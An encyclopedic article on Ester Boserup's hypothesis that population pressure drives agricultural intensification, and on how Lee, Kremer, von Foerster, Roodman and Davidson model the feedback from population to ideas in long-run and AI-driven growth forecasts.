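# The Boserup hypothesis and the link from population to innovation in models of AI-driven growth

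## What Boserup claimed about population and farming

The Boserup hypothesis is that when more people have to live from the same land, they take up farming methods that get more food out of it. The Danish economist Ester Boserup (1910–1999) put it forward in 1965 in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, drawing on several years of work in India, and widened it in 1981 in *Population and Technological Change*. Anthropologists, geographers and archaeologists still argue over it. It also matters to economics, because innovation depends on the number of people in models of very long-run growth, and some forecasts of explosive growth from AI build on those models. The models mostly rely on a different idea, that more people means more inventors. The two ideas are easy to confuse because in both, population growth drives changes in technology.

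Boserup argued against the view, which goes back to the English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus, that farming technique determines population. For Malthus, technique limits how much food a territory can yield, and the food supply limits how many people can live there. When technique improves, food becomes more plentiful, more children survive, and the population grows until food per person falls back to its earlier level. Economists build this into their models as the Malthusian assumption that population grows until income per person falls to a fixed level, so technology sets the size of the population. This account does not explain where better techniques come from.

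In 1965, Boserup treated population growth as the independent variable, whatever its cause, and asked how cultivators respond to it. She argued that population pressure, a rise in the number of people relative to the land they live on, makes the existing way of producing food insufficient. Cultivators respond with intensification, which means getting more food from the same land by cropping it more often, usually with more work per hectare.

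### From forest fallow to multi-cropping

Classical economists distinguished between cultivating new land and farming existing fields more intensively. Boserup thought this distinction was misleading, because land that looks unused is often lying fallow between crops. She replaced it with a scale of how often people grow crops on a given plot.

| System | Years under crops | Rest before the next crop |
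|---|---|---|
| Forest fallow | One or two | Twenty years or more, until forest returns |
| Bush fallow | From one or two up to about eight | Roughly six to ten years |
| Short fallow | One or more | A year or two, under wild grass |
| Annual cropping | Every year | A few months |
| Multi-cropping | Two or more crops a year | Little or none |

Forest fallow needs hardly any equipment. Cultivators fell the trees and burn them, and the fire clears the ground, kills most weeds and leaves ash that feeds the first crop. The soil is loose enough to plant with a digging stick. When people return to a plot after only six or eight years, bush has grown there instead of forest. Burning it leaves less ash, and more weeds survive. People now need a hoe to prepare the ground, they have to weed, and they may bring in leaves or turf from nearby land to make up for the missing ash.

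A fallow of a year or two leaves the field under grass. Burning does not kill grass roots, and breaking them up with a hoe is very slow, so Boserup associated the plough with short fallow. A plough would be useless in a clearing full of stumps. Ploughing requires draught animals, which graze on the resting fields and manure them. Annual cropping removes that pasture, so the farmer has to grow or fetch fodder, and collect and spread the manure. Multi-cropping generally adds irrigation, so the farmer also has to dig and clear canals, level land and, for rice, often transplant seedlings.

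Boserup argued that farmers' tools depend on how long they leave land fallow. In her view, people plant with digging sticks because a plough would gain them nothing on the land they farm, not because they don't know about ploughs.

In *An essay on the Boserupian model with particular emphasis on labour input*, Nakano (2014) found that in the stages before annual cropping, the length of the fallow falls along a hyperbola as population density increases. Simple arithmetic produces a curve of this kind. Suppose each person needs c hectares under crops, there are d people per hectare of territory, and a plot carries crops for k years and then rests for f years. The share of land under crops is cd, which must equal k/(k + f), so f = k/(cd) − k. If, for illustration, each person needs half a hectare and plots carry crops for one year, the land can rest for 19 years at 10 people per square kilometre,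 9 years at 20 people, and 4 years at 40. The first doubling of the population shortens the fallow by ten years and the second by five. On this reckoning, a community loses most of its forest while it is still thinly settled.

Each step toward shorter fallow adds tasks that longer fallow did not require. Boserup concluded that output per hectare rises while output per hour of work tends to fall. She thought this was true even with the plough. Ploughing grassland takes less time than hoeing it, but she argued that the right comparison is with a burnt clearing, which needed neither, and that feeding and caring for the animals also counts as work. As fallow shortens, a family can keep its food supply steady only by working longer hours.

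### Why farmers leave known methods unused

In Boserup's theory, population pressure drives the adoption of intensive methods only if those methods take more labour to produce the same food. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family needs 1,000 kilograms of grain a year, and that an hour's work yields 4 kilograms under long fallow and 2.5 under annual cropping. The family must then work 250 hours a year with long fallow or 400 with annual cropping. It will choose long fallow as long as there is enough land, even if it knows how to manure and plough, and will switch only when its neighbours' fields leave too little land. If the two yields were reversed, the family would adopt annual cropping at any population density, as soon as it learned of the method.

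Boserup's European case fits the first version. In western Europe the old rotations left part of the arable land fallow each year. Farmers later replaced the fallow with fodder crops, which feed livestock, and legumes, which also restore nitrogen to the soil. Historians have treated this change as an agricultural revolution, but Europeans had known these plants since antiquity. Boserup argued that until settlement became denser, farmers had no reason to sow, weed and haul fodder for animals that could feed themselves on the fallow. She also pointed to regions where cultivators went back to longer fallows after the population fell, which they would have been unlikely to do if the intensive methods had been simple improvements.

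The 1965 theory is mainly about the adoption of known methods and explains much less about where those methods come from. The economist Michael Kremer later based his model of population and technology on a different mechanism, the number of people who might have an idea. In 1981 Boserup partly addressed invention, arguing that inventions, and the acceptance of inventions from elsewhere, depend partly on demand, which rapid population growth can create. She also argued that technological change affects population in turn. According to the preface of the 1981 book, the earlier book had dealt only with the effects of population change and not with its causes.

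Boserup also did not claim that population pressure always leads to more intensive farming. People may not know a more intensive method, and then they face hunger or have to leave. If the population grows very fast, they may also not have time to make the investments that intensification requires, since terraces, canals and herds take years to build up. *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* is therefore less optimistic than its reputation suggests. In the outcome it treats as usual, people work harder to eat about as well as before.

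Boserup's account of secondary effects is more hopeful. Longer hours can form more regular work habits, a denser population can support a finer division of labour, and roads and schools cost less per head when more people share them. Over a long period, these changes may raise output per hour after intensification has lowered it. Formal models were slow to include these effects. Winfrey and Darity (1997), in *Increasing Returns and Intensification*, noted that three earlier mathematical versions of the theory had all assumed that techniques yielding more food demand longer hours. They then examined what happens in the long run if intensification itself brings increasing returns. The secondary effects matter more than the fallow sequence for any link between population and sustained growth, but Boserup supported them with much less detail.

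### Evidence on density and cropping

The best-supported part of the theory is that denser populations crop their land more often. In the 1970s the geographer B. L. Turner and colleagues compared 29 groups of subsistence farmers in the tropics and found that cropping frequency rose with population density. *Exploring Agricultural Livelihood Transitions with an Agent-Based Virtual Laboratory* later produced a similar curve by simulating farmers who decide how to use their labour and land. In the simulation, cropping frequency rose with density on every type of landscape tested, and it was generally higher where low rainfall limited yields. This shows that Boserup's mechanism is sufficient to produce the pattern, but not that it did so in the 29 groups.

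Comparisons between places at one date are weak evidence because fertile land both attracts people and supports frequent cropping. Evidence on the same households over time is better. Turner and Ali followed 265 households in six villages in Bangladesh from 1950 to 1986, a period of severe and growing land pressure. They took the results as support for a qualified version of Boserup's thesis, which they call induced intensification and which allows for the outcomes Malthus described as well as those Boserup did. Demand pushes farmers towards more intensive methods, but the environment, the available technology and the household's own circumstances help to determine whether output keeps up with demand, stagnates or falls behind.

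The Machakos district of Kenya is the success story that Boserup's followers cite most. *Can economic and environmental benefits associated with agricultural intensification be sustained* reports that as density grew, farmers there adopted new seed and fertiliser, put more labour and capital into each hectare, and spent part of the proceeds on soil and water conservation that reversed earlier degradation. Critics have answered that other influences could have confounded these effects. Results elsewhere in Africa are less encouraging. *Provisioning an Early City*, a study of farming around medieval Angkor in Cambodia, summarises research showing that present-day smallholders in sub-Saharan Africa use more fertiliser as density rises, but that farm size and income per farm both fall. In the Ethiopian highlands, according to *Farm forests, seasonal hunger, and biomass poverty*, farmers who move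 to annual cereal cropping without good management or high inputs can end up in a cycle of degraded land and yearly hunger. The limits Boserup set on her own theory allow for such cases, in which farming intensifies without the later gains.

It is harder to establish whether density was the cause at all. Henley (2005) quotes the geographer Harold Brookfield, who doubted that anyone could readily tell whether population growth had made people change their farming or had only helped them to seize an opportunity. Brookfield found it easier to observe farmers responding to prices than to a small drop in what an extra hour of work brings in, the signal Boserup's theory relies on. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because growing populations and growing markets often occur together, and a correlation between density and cropping frequency cannot separate their effects.

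Some people also intensify farming without population pressure. The Lun Dayeh of the Kerayan district in Indonesian Borneo grow rice in permanent irrigated fields, although very few people live there. Padoch (1985), in *Labor efficiency and intensity of land use in rice production*, compared the labour efficiency of permanent and shifting fields in the district and explained the choice between them by labour efficiency, local environment and history. She objected that Boserup's hypothesis is "environment-free". The case weakens the claim that population density alone can predict which farming system people use, but it does little to weaken the reasoning about labour. If permanent fields in a particular valley yield enough for the work they take, people have no reason to wait for population pressure before adopting them.

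### Does output per hour really fall?

Everything else depends on this premise, and the evidence for it is mixed. Hunt (2000), in *Labor Productivity and Agricultural Development*, set out a "rise thesis" and a "decline thesis" and tested them on rice by comparing two extremes of cultivation. In swidden, cultivators slash and burn hillside vegetation, plant with a stick, weed by hand and then leave the plot to a long fallow. In annual wet rice farming, they work level valley land with animal-drawn ploughs, irrigation and transplanted seedlings. Hunt found that irrigated rice yields much more than swidden rice both per hectare and per hour of work, whereas on Boserup's account it should yield less per hour.

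The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Hunt concedes in the notes that technology and landform differ along with the labour, so the ratio of output to work reflects all three. A flat, well-watered valley would probably reward an hour's work better than a steep slope under many methods. Boserup's claim is about what happens when a given community shortens the fallow on the land it has. The underlying records are also hard to use, because field researchers reported harvests by volume, in local measures whose size is sometimes uncertain, and a reviewer has to convert these into weights. Other scholars of the region have reached the opposite conclusion. Dove (1985) held that wet rice in Indonesia maximises the return to land and capital, while swidden maximises the return to labour. Dove added that wet rice also spread for a political reason, since a central government can more easily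 take a share of the harvest from it.

A fairer test holds the crop and terrain roughly constant and lets only the fallow vary. Nakano did this with 17 cases of upland rice swidden in Southeast Asia. Across all 17, longer fallows did not go with higher labour productivity. When Nakano separated the eight equatorial cases from the nine in the monsoon zone, productivity did tend to fall as the fallow shortened, and leaving out two outliers made the trend in the monsoon group statistically significant. Seven cases picked in that way are weak support, but they suggest that climate can hide the expected effect. Nielsen, Mertz and Noweg (2006), in *The Rationality of Shifting Cultivation Systems*, studied two Iban communities in Sarawak, Malaysia, through two farming seasons. They could neither verify nor reject Boserup's main premise, that fields need more labour after a short fallow. They did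 find that hill rice could compete with common forms of paid work off the farm, so farmers who kept growing it had economic as well as traditional reasons. This supports Boserup's view that shifting cultivators economise on effort.

### The break at industrial farming

In her 1981 book, Boserup tried to extend the argument to the industrial age using national statistics. She sorted countries into ten classes of population density, each covering densities twice as high as the class before. She also ranked them for 1970 by energy use per person, telephones per 1,000 inhabitants, life expectancy and literacy, all weighted equally, and divided the ranking into five technology groups of equal size. Dense countries were most common in the top group, but the number of sparsely settled ones did not fall steadily from the bottom group to the top. Boserup acknowledged that the correlation between density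 and technology was weaker than it seemed to have been before the industrial revolution, and that a thinly populated area had become the leading industrial nation in little more than a century.

Fischer-Kowalski, Krausmann, Mayer and Schaffartzik re-examine these data in a chapter of *Ester Boserup's Legacy on Sustainability*, edited by Fischer-Kowalski, Reenberg and colleagues (2014). Across countries, output per hectare rises with density and output per worker falls, and they count this as confirmation of the 1965 thesis. The evidence on output per worker is weak, because when countries are grouped by technology it falls with density only in the top group, the industrial countries, and because output per worker is not the same as output per hour. When countries are arranged by level of technology instead of density, output per hectare and output per worker both rise, with a sharp break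 at the industrial end.

The chapter's explanation is based on energy. Boserup's index mostly tracks the use of fossil fuels, which her gradual scale has no place for. An agrarian society has to get its energy from the land, so its farms must produce far more energy than they use. In Central Europe before industrialisation, farms produced about ten units of energy for each one used, and even a well-run system needed some ten farming families to support one or two other households. An industrial society can put more energy into farming, as fuel, machines and fertiliser, than it gets out, and farmers work fewer hours as yields rise. *Socio-ecological trajectories in a rural Austrian region from 1961 to 2011* makes the related point that neither Malthus nor Boserup meant their frameworks for industrial societies. It cites an overview of more than 130 European case studies in which population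 was less often a driver of land-use change than economic, technological and institutional factors were. Where a new method saves labour, farmers have reason to adopt it however much land they have, so Boserup's argument no longer needs population pressure to explain its adoption.

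## How Lee and Kremer made population a source of ideas

Economists who model very long-run growth have mostly traced better techniques to the size of the population. A larger population could improve technology through pressure, as Boserup argued, or through numbers, because each person has some small chance of inventing something. The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a growing population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries benefit everyone. Another economist, Julian Simon, took up the argument in books published in 1977 and 1981.

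The numbers mechanism works because ideas are nonrival: any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Two families who share a field each get less from it, but both can make full use of a new crop rotation. Working out the rotation takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers adopt it or a million. So a population ten times as large, with the same talent per head, should produce ten times as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The pressure mechanism, by contrast, can work in a single crowded village that already knows a more intensive method.

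Writers on population often merge the claim that need drives innovation with the claim that more people produce more ideas. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009), a critical review, describes Kremer as putting into quantitative form an approach that Kuznets and Boserup had both developed in words. The difference matters because prosperity relieves need but does not reduce the number of people who might have an idea.

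### Lee's synthesis of Malthus and Boserup

The economist and demographer Ronald Lee combined Malthus's account with Boserup's in a 1986 chapter, "Malthus and Boserup: a dynamic synthesis", and in a 1988 paper. Pryor and Maurer had already built a growth model on the insights of both in *On Induced Economic Change In Precapitalist Societies* (1982). People in their model respond to diminishing returns partly by changing how hard they work, which is close to Boserup's own reasoning about labour. Given this earlier model, *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* is generous in calling Lee's the first dynamic model with both a Malthusian and a Boserupian feedback.

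In Lee's 1988 model, a fixed stock of natural resources combines with population and technology to produce output. Population grows faster when output per person is higher, as in Malthus, and technology improves faster when population is larger. Each growth rate depends on the logarithms of population and technology. Growth can therefore speed up without limit, but population and technology remain finite at every date.

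Readers disagree about which mechanism Lee's model uses. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wrote that Lee had adopted Boserup's pressure argument. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, attributes the same equation to Kuznets. The abstract of the grant behind the 1988 paper, reproduced in the database Grantome, describes technological change as "spurred by increases in population" but gives no reason.

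Lee found that if population growth speeds up for an outside reason, income first falls, perhaps for several centuries, and then rises without limit. He also found that faster population growth is desirable only if the rate at which society discounts the future is below the ratio of two parameters, one for induced technical progress and one for diminishing returns.

An equation in which technology grows faster when population is larger reproduces both results. Let b be the fall in log income per person for each unit rise in log population, with technology held constant. Let m be the rise in technology's growth rate for the same rise in population. If the population growth rate rises by n, then after t years log population is higher by nt, and crowding has lowered log income per person by bnt. Faster technological progress has raised it by mnt²/2, because each year's extra progress adds to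 the last. Income per person is therefore below its old path until year 2b/m and above it afterward. If m/b were half a percent a year, income would take 400 years to return to its old path. The gains and losses, discounted at rate r, have a positive sum only when r is less than m/b, which is Lee's condition.

If population pressure drove innovation instead, so that technology improved faster only when income per person was low, faster population growth would push income down until technology improved fast enough to offset it, and income would stay at that lower level. Kremer therefore seems right about where Lee found the idea, and Roodman about how the equation works. Some of Boserup's argument would also fit the equation. With land fixed, more people means a denser population, and she thought density brought a finer division of labour and cheaper roads. Lee later credited her with supply-side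 as well as demand-side reasons, and grouped his model with Kremer's.

### Kremer's objection to pressure

Kremer doubted that need could explain technological change over the long run. If need drives invention, people should put less effort into inventing as they grow richer, but he argued that income and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history.

The objection is strong for the past two centuries but weaker for the millennia before them, when income hardly moved. DeLong, in *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, estimates that technology improved about sixfold between 3000 BCE and 1500, or roughly 4% a century, and that the typical person in 1500 was not much better off as a result. But steady income raises a different problem for the pressure mechanism. If income per person stays the same, need presumably does too, and technology should improve at a steady rate,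 whereas population growth actually accelerated.

A follower of Boserup could answer that families worked longer to keep their food supply steady, so need grew without showing up in income figures. This could explain the acceleration only if output per hour kept falling for thousands of years, and the evidence for such a fall is mixed even on farms that researchers can observe directly.

### The simple model

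Kremer's simplest model has three parts. The first is production. Output is

Y = A p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, and Kremer sets its quantity at 1 so that it drops out. Because α is below 1, each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Income per person is Y/p = A p^(α−1), which falls as population grows unless technology improves.

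The second part is the Malthusian assumption that population adjusts at once, so income per person stays constant. This makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer puts land's share of output, 1 − α, at about a third, so population varies with the cube of technology, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The third part is invention. Each person's chance of inventing something is the same in a large population as in a small one, and inventions improve technology in proportion to its existing level. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate gp. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

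growth rate of population = gp/(1−α)

The population growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. This is the ideas feedback loop, in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives the example of world population growing from 10 to 100 million. There are then ten times as many potential inventors, so the growth rate is ten times as high. Since that rate applies to ten times as many people, the yearly increase in population is a hundred times as large.

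Kremer's main regression estimates that the annual population growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for every additional billion people. World population was about 0.9 billion in 1800, which implies growth of 0.47% a year. From there, the equation implies that population would double in 106 years, again in another 53 and again in about 26. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite, and population would reach infinity after 1/(0.00524 × 0.9), or about 212 years, in 2012. The equation is roughly right for a century and a half, running a little ahead of the actual population of 1.8 billion in 1920 and 3.7 billion in 1970. For 1990 it gives 8.7 billion, against an actual 5.3 billion.

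Kremer did not expect the equation to hold that long, because population cannot adjust instantly to income. His fuller model limits the speed of that adjustment, so population eventually cannot keep up with technology and income per person rises. Once income is high enough, people have fewer children and population growth slows.

The model also does not imply that more populous countries are more inventive or richer. Technology spreads, so Belgium, in Kremer's example, could use inventions from all over the world despite having fewer people than Zaire. Research productivity may rise with income, which crowding can lower. Kremer calculated that if land's share of income is one third, a population increase not caused by better technology would slow technological progress only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. This matters less over the long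 run, because population in the model grows in response to better technology, and income does not fall.

### If ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that a given number of people raises technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones thought this arbitrary. It implies that growth in productivity should rise with population, and in the decades after the Second World War it did not. Kremer therefore adopted a more general equation from Jones:

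new ideas per year = g p^ψ A^φ

The exponent φ measures the effect of existing technology on new ideas. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones and negative if people find the easiest ideas first. The exponent ψ measures the effect of the number of researchers. It is below 1 if people duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they make each other more productive, as Kuznets believed, citing the concentration of innovation in cities.

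Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g p^ψ A^(φ−1). Under the Malthusian assumption A is proportional to p^(1−α), and substituting this makes the growth rate of population proportional to p raised to the power

ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

In the simple model, φ, ψ and the exponent are all 1. Growth accelerates whenever the exponent is positive. Groth works through the other cases, with ψ set to 1, in the lecture notes *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model* (2014). If the exponent is zero, population grows at a constant rate and income stays near subsistence. If it is negative, growth slows. With α at two thirds and ψ at 1, growth accelerates as long as φ is greater than −2, so ideas could become much harder to find without preventing acceleration, provided that population kept rising with output.

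Kremer used two conditions to set φ and ψ. The first is that the exponent was historically about 1. The second is that in the modern period, on Jones's account, technology grows at ψn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of population. Taking technology growth as 2% a year and population growth as 1%, with α = 2/3, gives φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. The exponent is then 6/5 − (1/3)(3/5) = 1, as the first condition requires. Two equations in two unknowns fit exactly, so this calibrates the model but does not test it. The values are also sensitive to n. If n were 2%, the same conditions would give φ = −1/2 and ψ = 3/2, and existing knowledge would hinder new discoveries.

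Population figures alone cannot establish that population affects invention. If ψ were 0 and φ were 4, population would have no effect, technological growth would depend only on the existing level of technology, and the exponent would still be 1. Kremer used modern data to reject this case. With φ at 4, a doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high, but technology doubled after the war without any such acceleration. Growth in income per person never accelerated in the way that any φ above 1 would require. So φ is at most 1, and ψ must be about 1 or more for the exponent to be near 1.

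This is a good argument if φ has been constant. Kremer conceded that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then dropped. He found that implausible because research requires people and systematic science should have made each discovery more useful to the next. Even so, his case for the numbers mechanism depends on applying twentieth-century evidence to the Stone Age.

### A million years of population figures

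Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million B.C. to 1990. The series has 37 growth periods, which are long at the start and only decades at the end. When he regressed the population growth rate on the level of population, the R² was 0.92 and the intercept was close to zero, as the simple model implies. Dropping the periods before 200 B.C. changed the coefficient on population only from 0.524 to 0.537. Giving longer periods more weight lowered the coefficient to 0.504 and the R² to 0.62. When he estimated the exponent on population instead of fixing it, the estimates ran from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960.

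Estimates of ancient population are very uncertain. For 4000 B.C., Kremer's main source gives 7 million people, while an older series by the ecologist Edward Deevey gives 86.5 million. Yet a regression on Deevey's figures gives a coefficient of 0.522, almost the same as the main one. Kremer took such agreement as a sign that the result was robust to measurement error. But the coefficients seem to agree because the ancient observations hardly affect them. Growth was close to zero in all of those observations, and the large differences in growth come from the last few centuries. The researcher Ben Garfinkel later developed this criticism further.

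Kremer's partial answer was to average over very long periods. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 B.C., by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. No plausible error in the estimates removes the jump from the first period to the second. But a single event, the invention of agriculture, could have caused that jump even if population had no steady effect on technology.

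Kremer also considered whether the compilers of the population figures had built his result into them, and he thought they had not. As far as he could tell, they pictured population rising after a major invention and then levelling off. Filling gaps by assuming constant growth would have weakened the relationship he found. Random errors would weaken it too, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too fast.

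Roodman objects to Kremer's statistical method. A plague or a good century changes the population from which all later growth starts, so shocks build on one another, but Kremer's method adds one independent error to each period. Its assumptions about five-year periods also contradict its assumptions about ten-year ones. The method may therefore understate how often extreme outcomes occur, which makes its small standard errors hard to trust.

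A more basic problem is that population and its growth rate both accelerated, so anything else that accelerated would fit as well. Kremer found that the calendar year was almost useless as a substitute for population, but that an exponential function of the year could displace population for some values of the constant. He argued that few economic quantities grew that way, and that an explanation derived from theory is better than a curve chosen to fit the data. That is a reason to prefer his model, but a correlation in a single series for the whole world cannot show that population was the cause.

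### Regions that rising seas cut off

Separate worlds with populations of different sizes would provide better evidence, and something close to that arose at the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 B.C., melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. The people in these regions then had almost no contact with one another until after 1492. If all the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and, by the numbers mechanism, their technology should have advanced faster.

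The comparison also distinguishes the effect of population size from that of population pressure, although Kremer used it to argue against theories in which population has no effect at all. Pressure depends on people per unit of land, which he assumed was the same everywhere at the start. If pressure drove innovation, a small region should therefore have done about as well as a large one.

By 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas with their cities, farming and calendars, then mainland Australia, whose people hunted and gathered, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. If technology had nothing to do with area, the chance of four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated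 them, and counting the island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

Kremer then tried to predict population densities. He assumed that land was equally good everywhere and chose the strength of the feedback between population and technology so that his model matched the Old World's density.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
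| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model's ranking of the regions is more persuasive than its numbers. It correctly predicts that density hardly rose in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. The fit also requires a loop more than six times as strong as the one in the regressions. Kremer suggested several reasons, including a starting population that was too low and the treatment of sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World despite very little contact across the Sahara. Changing both raises the Americas figure to about 0.2.

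Even the ranking has other possible explanations, because a large landmass tends to have more of other resources as well as more people. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that Eurasia had nearly all the large mammals that people could domesticate, along with many of the best wild grains, and that its east–west axis let crops spread through similar climates. Such differences could explain why the Old World was ahead of the Americas, and why both were ahead of Australia, even if population had no effect on invention. Five regions are too few to separate the explanations statistically.

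Tasmania is the hardest case for the species explanation because its people once shared the mainland's technology and neither place had farming. After the separation, the Tasmanians lost skills such as making bone tools, and Diamond himself attributed their simple technology to their small numbers. The loss does not quite fit Kremer's model either, since technology in it can only improve. Kremer noted that if technology also decayed, a small enough population could lose technology over time, as may have happened on Flinders Island.

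Later researchers looked for more cases, with mixed results. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that the larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones. Collard, Kemery and Banks (2005) compared twenty groups of hunter-gatherers and found that the risk of running short of food explained their tools better than population size did. One reply is that hunter-gatherers learn from neighbouring groups, so counting only the people in one group misses many of those whose ideas the group uses.

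Comparisons between modern countries have the same problem in a stronger form. Simon reported that across poorer countries, population growth was uncorrelated with growth in income per person, although denser countries tended to grow faster. Since nearly every country can now use the same ideas, neither finding is much evidence of where the ideas came from. Longer records may not help, because in Lee's model a temporary rise in population lowers income while it lasts, and this hides the gain in technology even when the rise and fall take as long as 500 years.

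## Hyperbolic growth and why the loop stopped

In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is one case of a more general equation,

growth rate of y = s y^B

where y is the size of whatever is growing, s is a positive constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, y always grows at the rate s, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic: its rate rises with the size of what is growing, so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer's simple model has B = 1.

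Any positive B has this effect. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes less time. It takes half as long if B is 1, 71% as long if B is 0.5, and 93% as long if B is 0.1. Times that shrink by a constant proportion have a finite sum, however slowly they shrink. Solving the equation gives that sum:

years until infinity = 1/(B × current growth rate)

At a current growth rate of 2%, this is 50 years if B is 1, 100 years if B is 0.5 and 500 years if B is 0.1. But the growth rate has to rise with a power of y, not just with its logarithm as in Lee's model.

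### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known use of the equation dates from November 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the result as

population in year t = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

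The exponent is 1/B, so B is about 1.01. The formula's date for infinite population, 2026.87, is 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The year was easy to reproduce. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner started from 3.73 billion people in 1972, growing at just under 1.9% a year. With B = 1, the rule above puts infinite population 54 years later, again in 2026.

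The table compares the formula with actual population, using Kremer's figures up to 1990. The 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 47 |

For thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* puts the divergence in the late 1970s, while a historian whom Gibbs interviewed puts it around 1993. Both dates make sense. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, and the formula's growth rate overtook the actual rate in the mid-1970s, but population was then so far above the curve that the curve took almost two more decades to catch up. According to Shendruk's *Good news! The world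 won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), the formula had population doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

On the predicted date, the world had a little over 8 billion people. The United Nations expects 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster and his colleagues never believed in the date when they published it in 1960, and expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population down. Cohen says the prediction failed because they did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

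### Roodman's model of world output

Slower population growth does not by itself mean slower economic growth. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), applied the same equation to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, and added a term for gradual decay and a random shock at every instant. With the shocks, the model produces a range of possible histories instead of a single curve.

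Roodman's preferred estimate uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With 2019 output as the starting point, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Two versions with data going back a million years give medians of 2041 and 2060. Raising or lowering the older output figures by their margin of uncertainty moves the preferred estimate's median only to 2043 or 2050. Roodman does not expect infinite output and concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory assumes.

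The preferred version has only one variable, gross world product, so population is implicit. Roodman also wrote down a fuller model in which population, capital, skills and technology all grow through the reinvestment of output, but it has no general solution, so Roodman uses the single equation instead. Population is also implicit in the data. For the period before 1500, Roodman had estimates of world income per person for only a few dates, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The ancient part of the series is therefore mostly population estimates converted into dollars, and it cannot show the separate effect of population on output. When Roodman fitted the model to population alone, the median date moved to 2175, presumably because of falling fertility worldwide.

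The model fits the last two centuries badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher within the model's predicted range, so the industrial revolution came faster than the model implies. Since 1960 each observation has been lower in the range than the one before, because growth has not accelerated as predicted.

This slowdown also makes the date of 2047 hard to believe, because the model calculates growth from the level of output and ignores how fast the economy has recently been growing. Under the rule for the time until infinity, which leaves out the shocks, and with B at 0.55, output can become infinite 28 years after 2019 only if it was growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year. At that rate, it would take about 50 years to become infinite.

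### How falling fertility broke the loop

Davidson (2021) explains why growth stopped accelerating in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. For most of the last 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable, meaning that their quantity rose when output rose, and this kept the ideas feedback loop running. Then, from about 1880, rich countries went through the demographic transition, after which higher income went with fewer children. More output no longer brought more people, and capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year.

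With Kremer's calibrated values, φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5, the growth rate of technology depends heavily on whether population rises with it. Technology grows at the rate g p^ψ A^(φ−1). If population varies with the cube of technology, this rate is proportional to A³, so doubling technology multiplies the rate by eight. If population is fixed, the same research equation makes the rate proportional to A^(−0.6), so doubling technology lowers the rate by about a third.

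Fertility began to fall in rich countries around 1880, but world population growth kept rising, from about 0.8% a year in 1900 to 2% in the 1960s. If everyone in the world had been equally likely to invent something, technological progress should have sped up during those decades. Davidson's explanation therefore works best if most new ideas came from the countries where fertility had already fallen.

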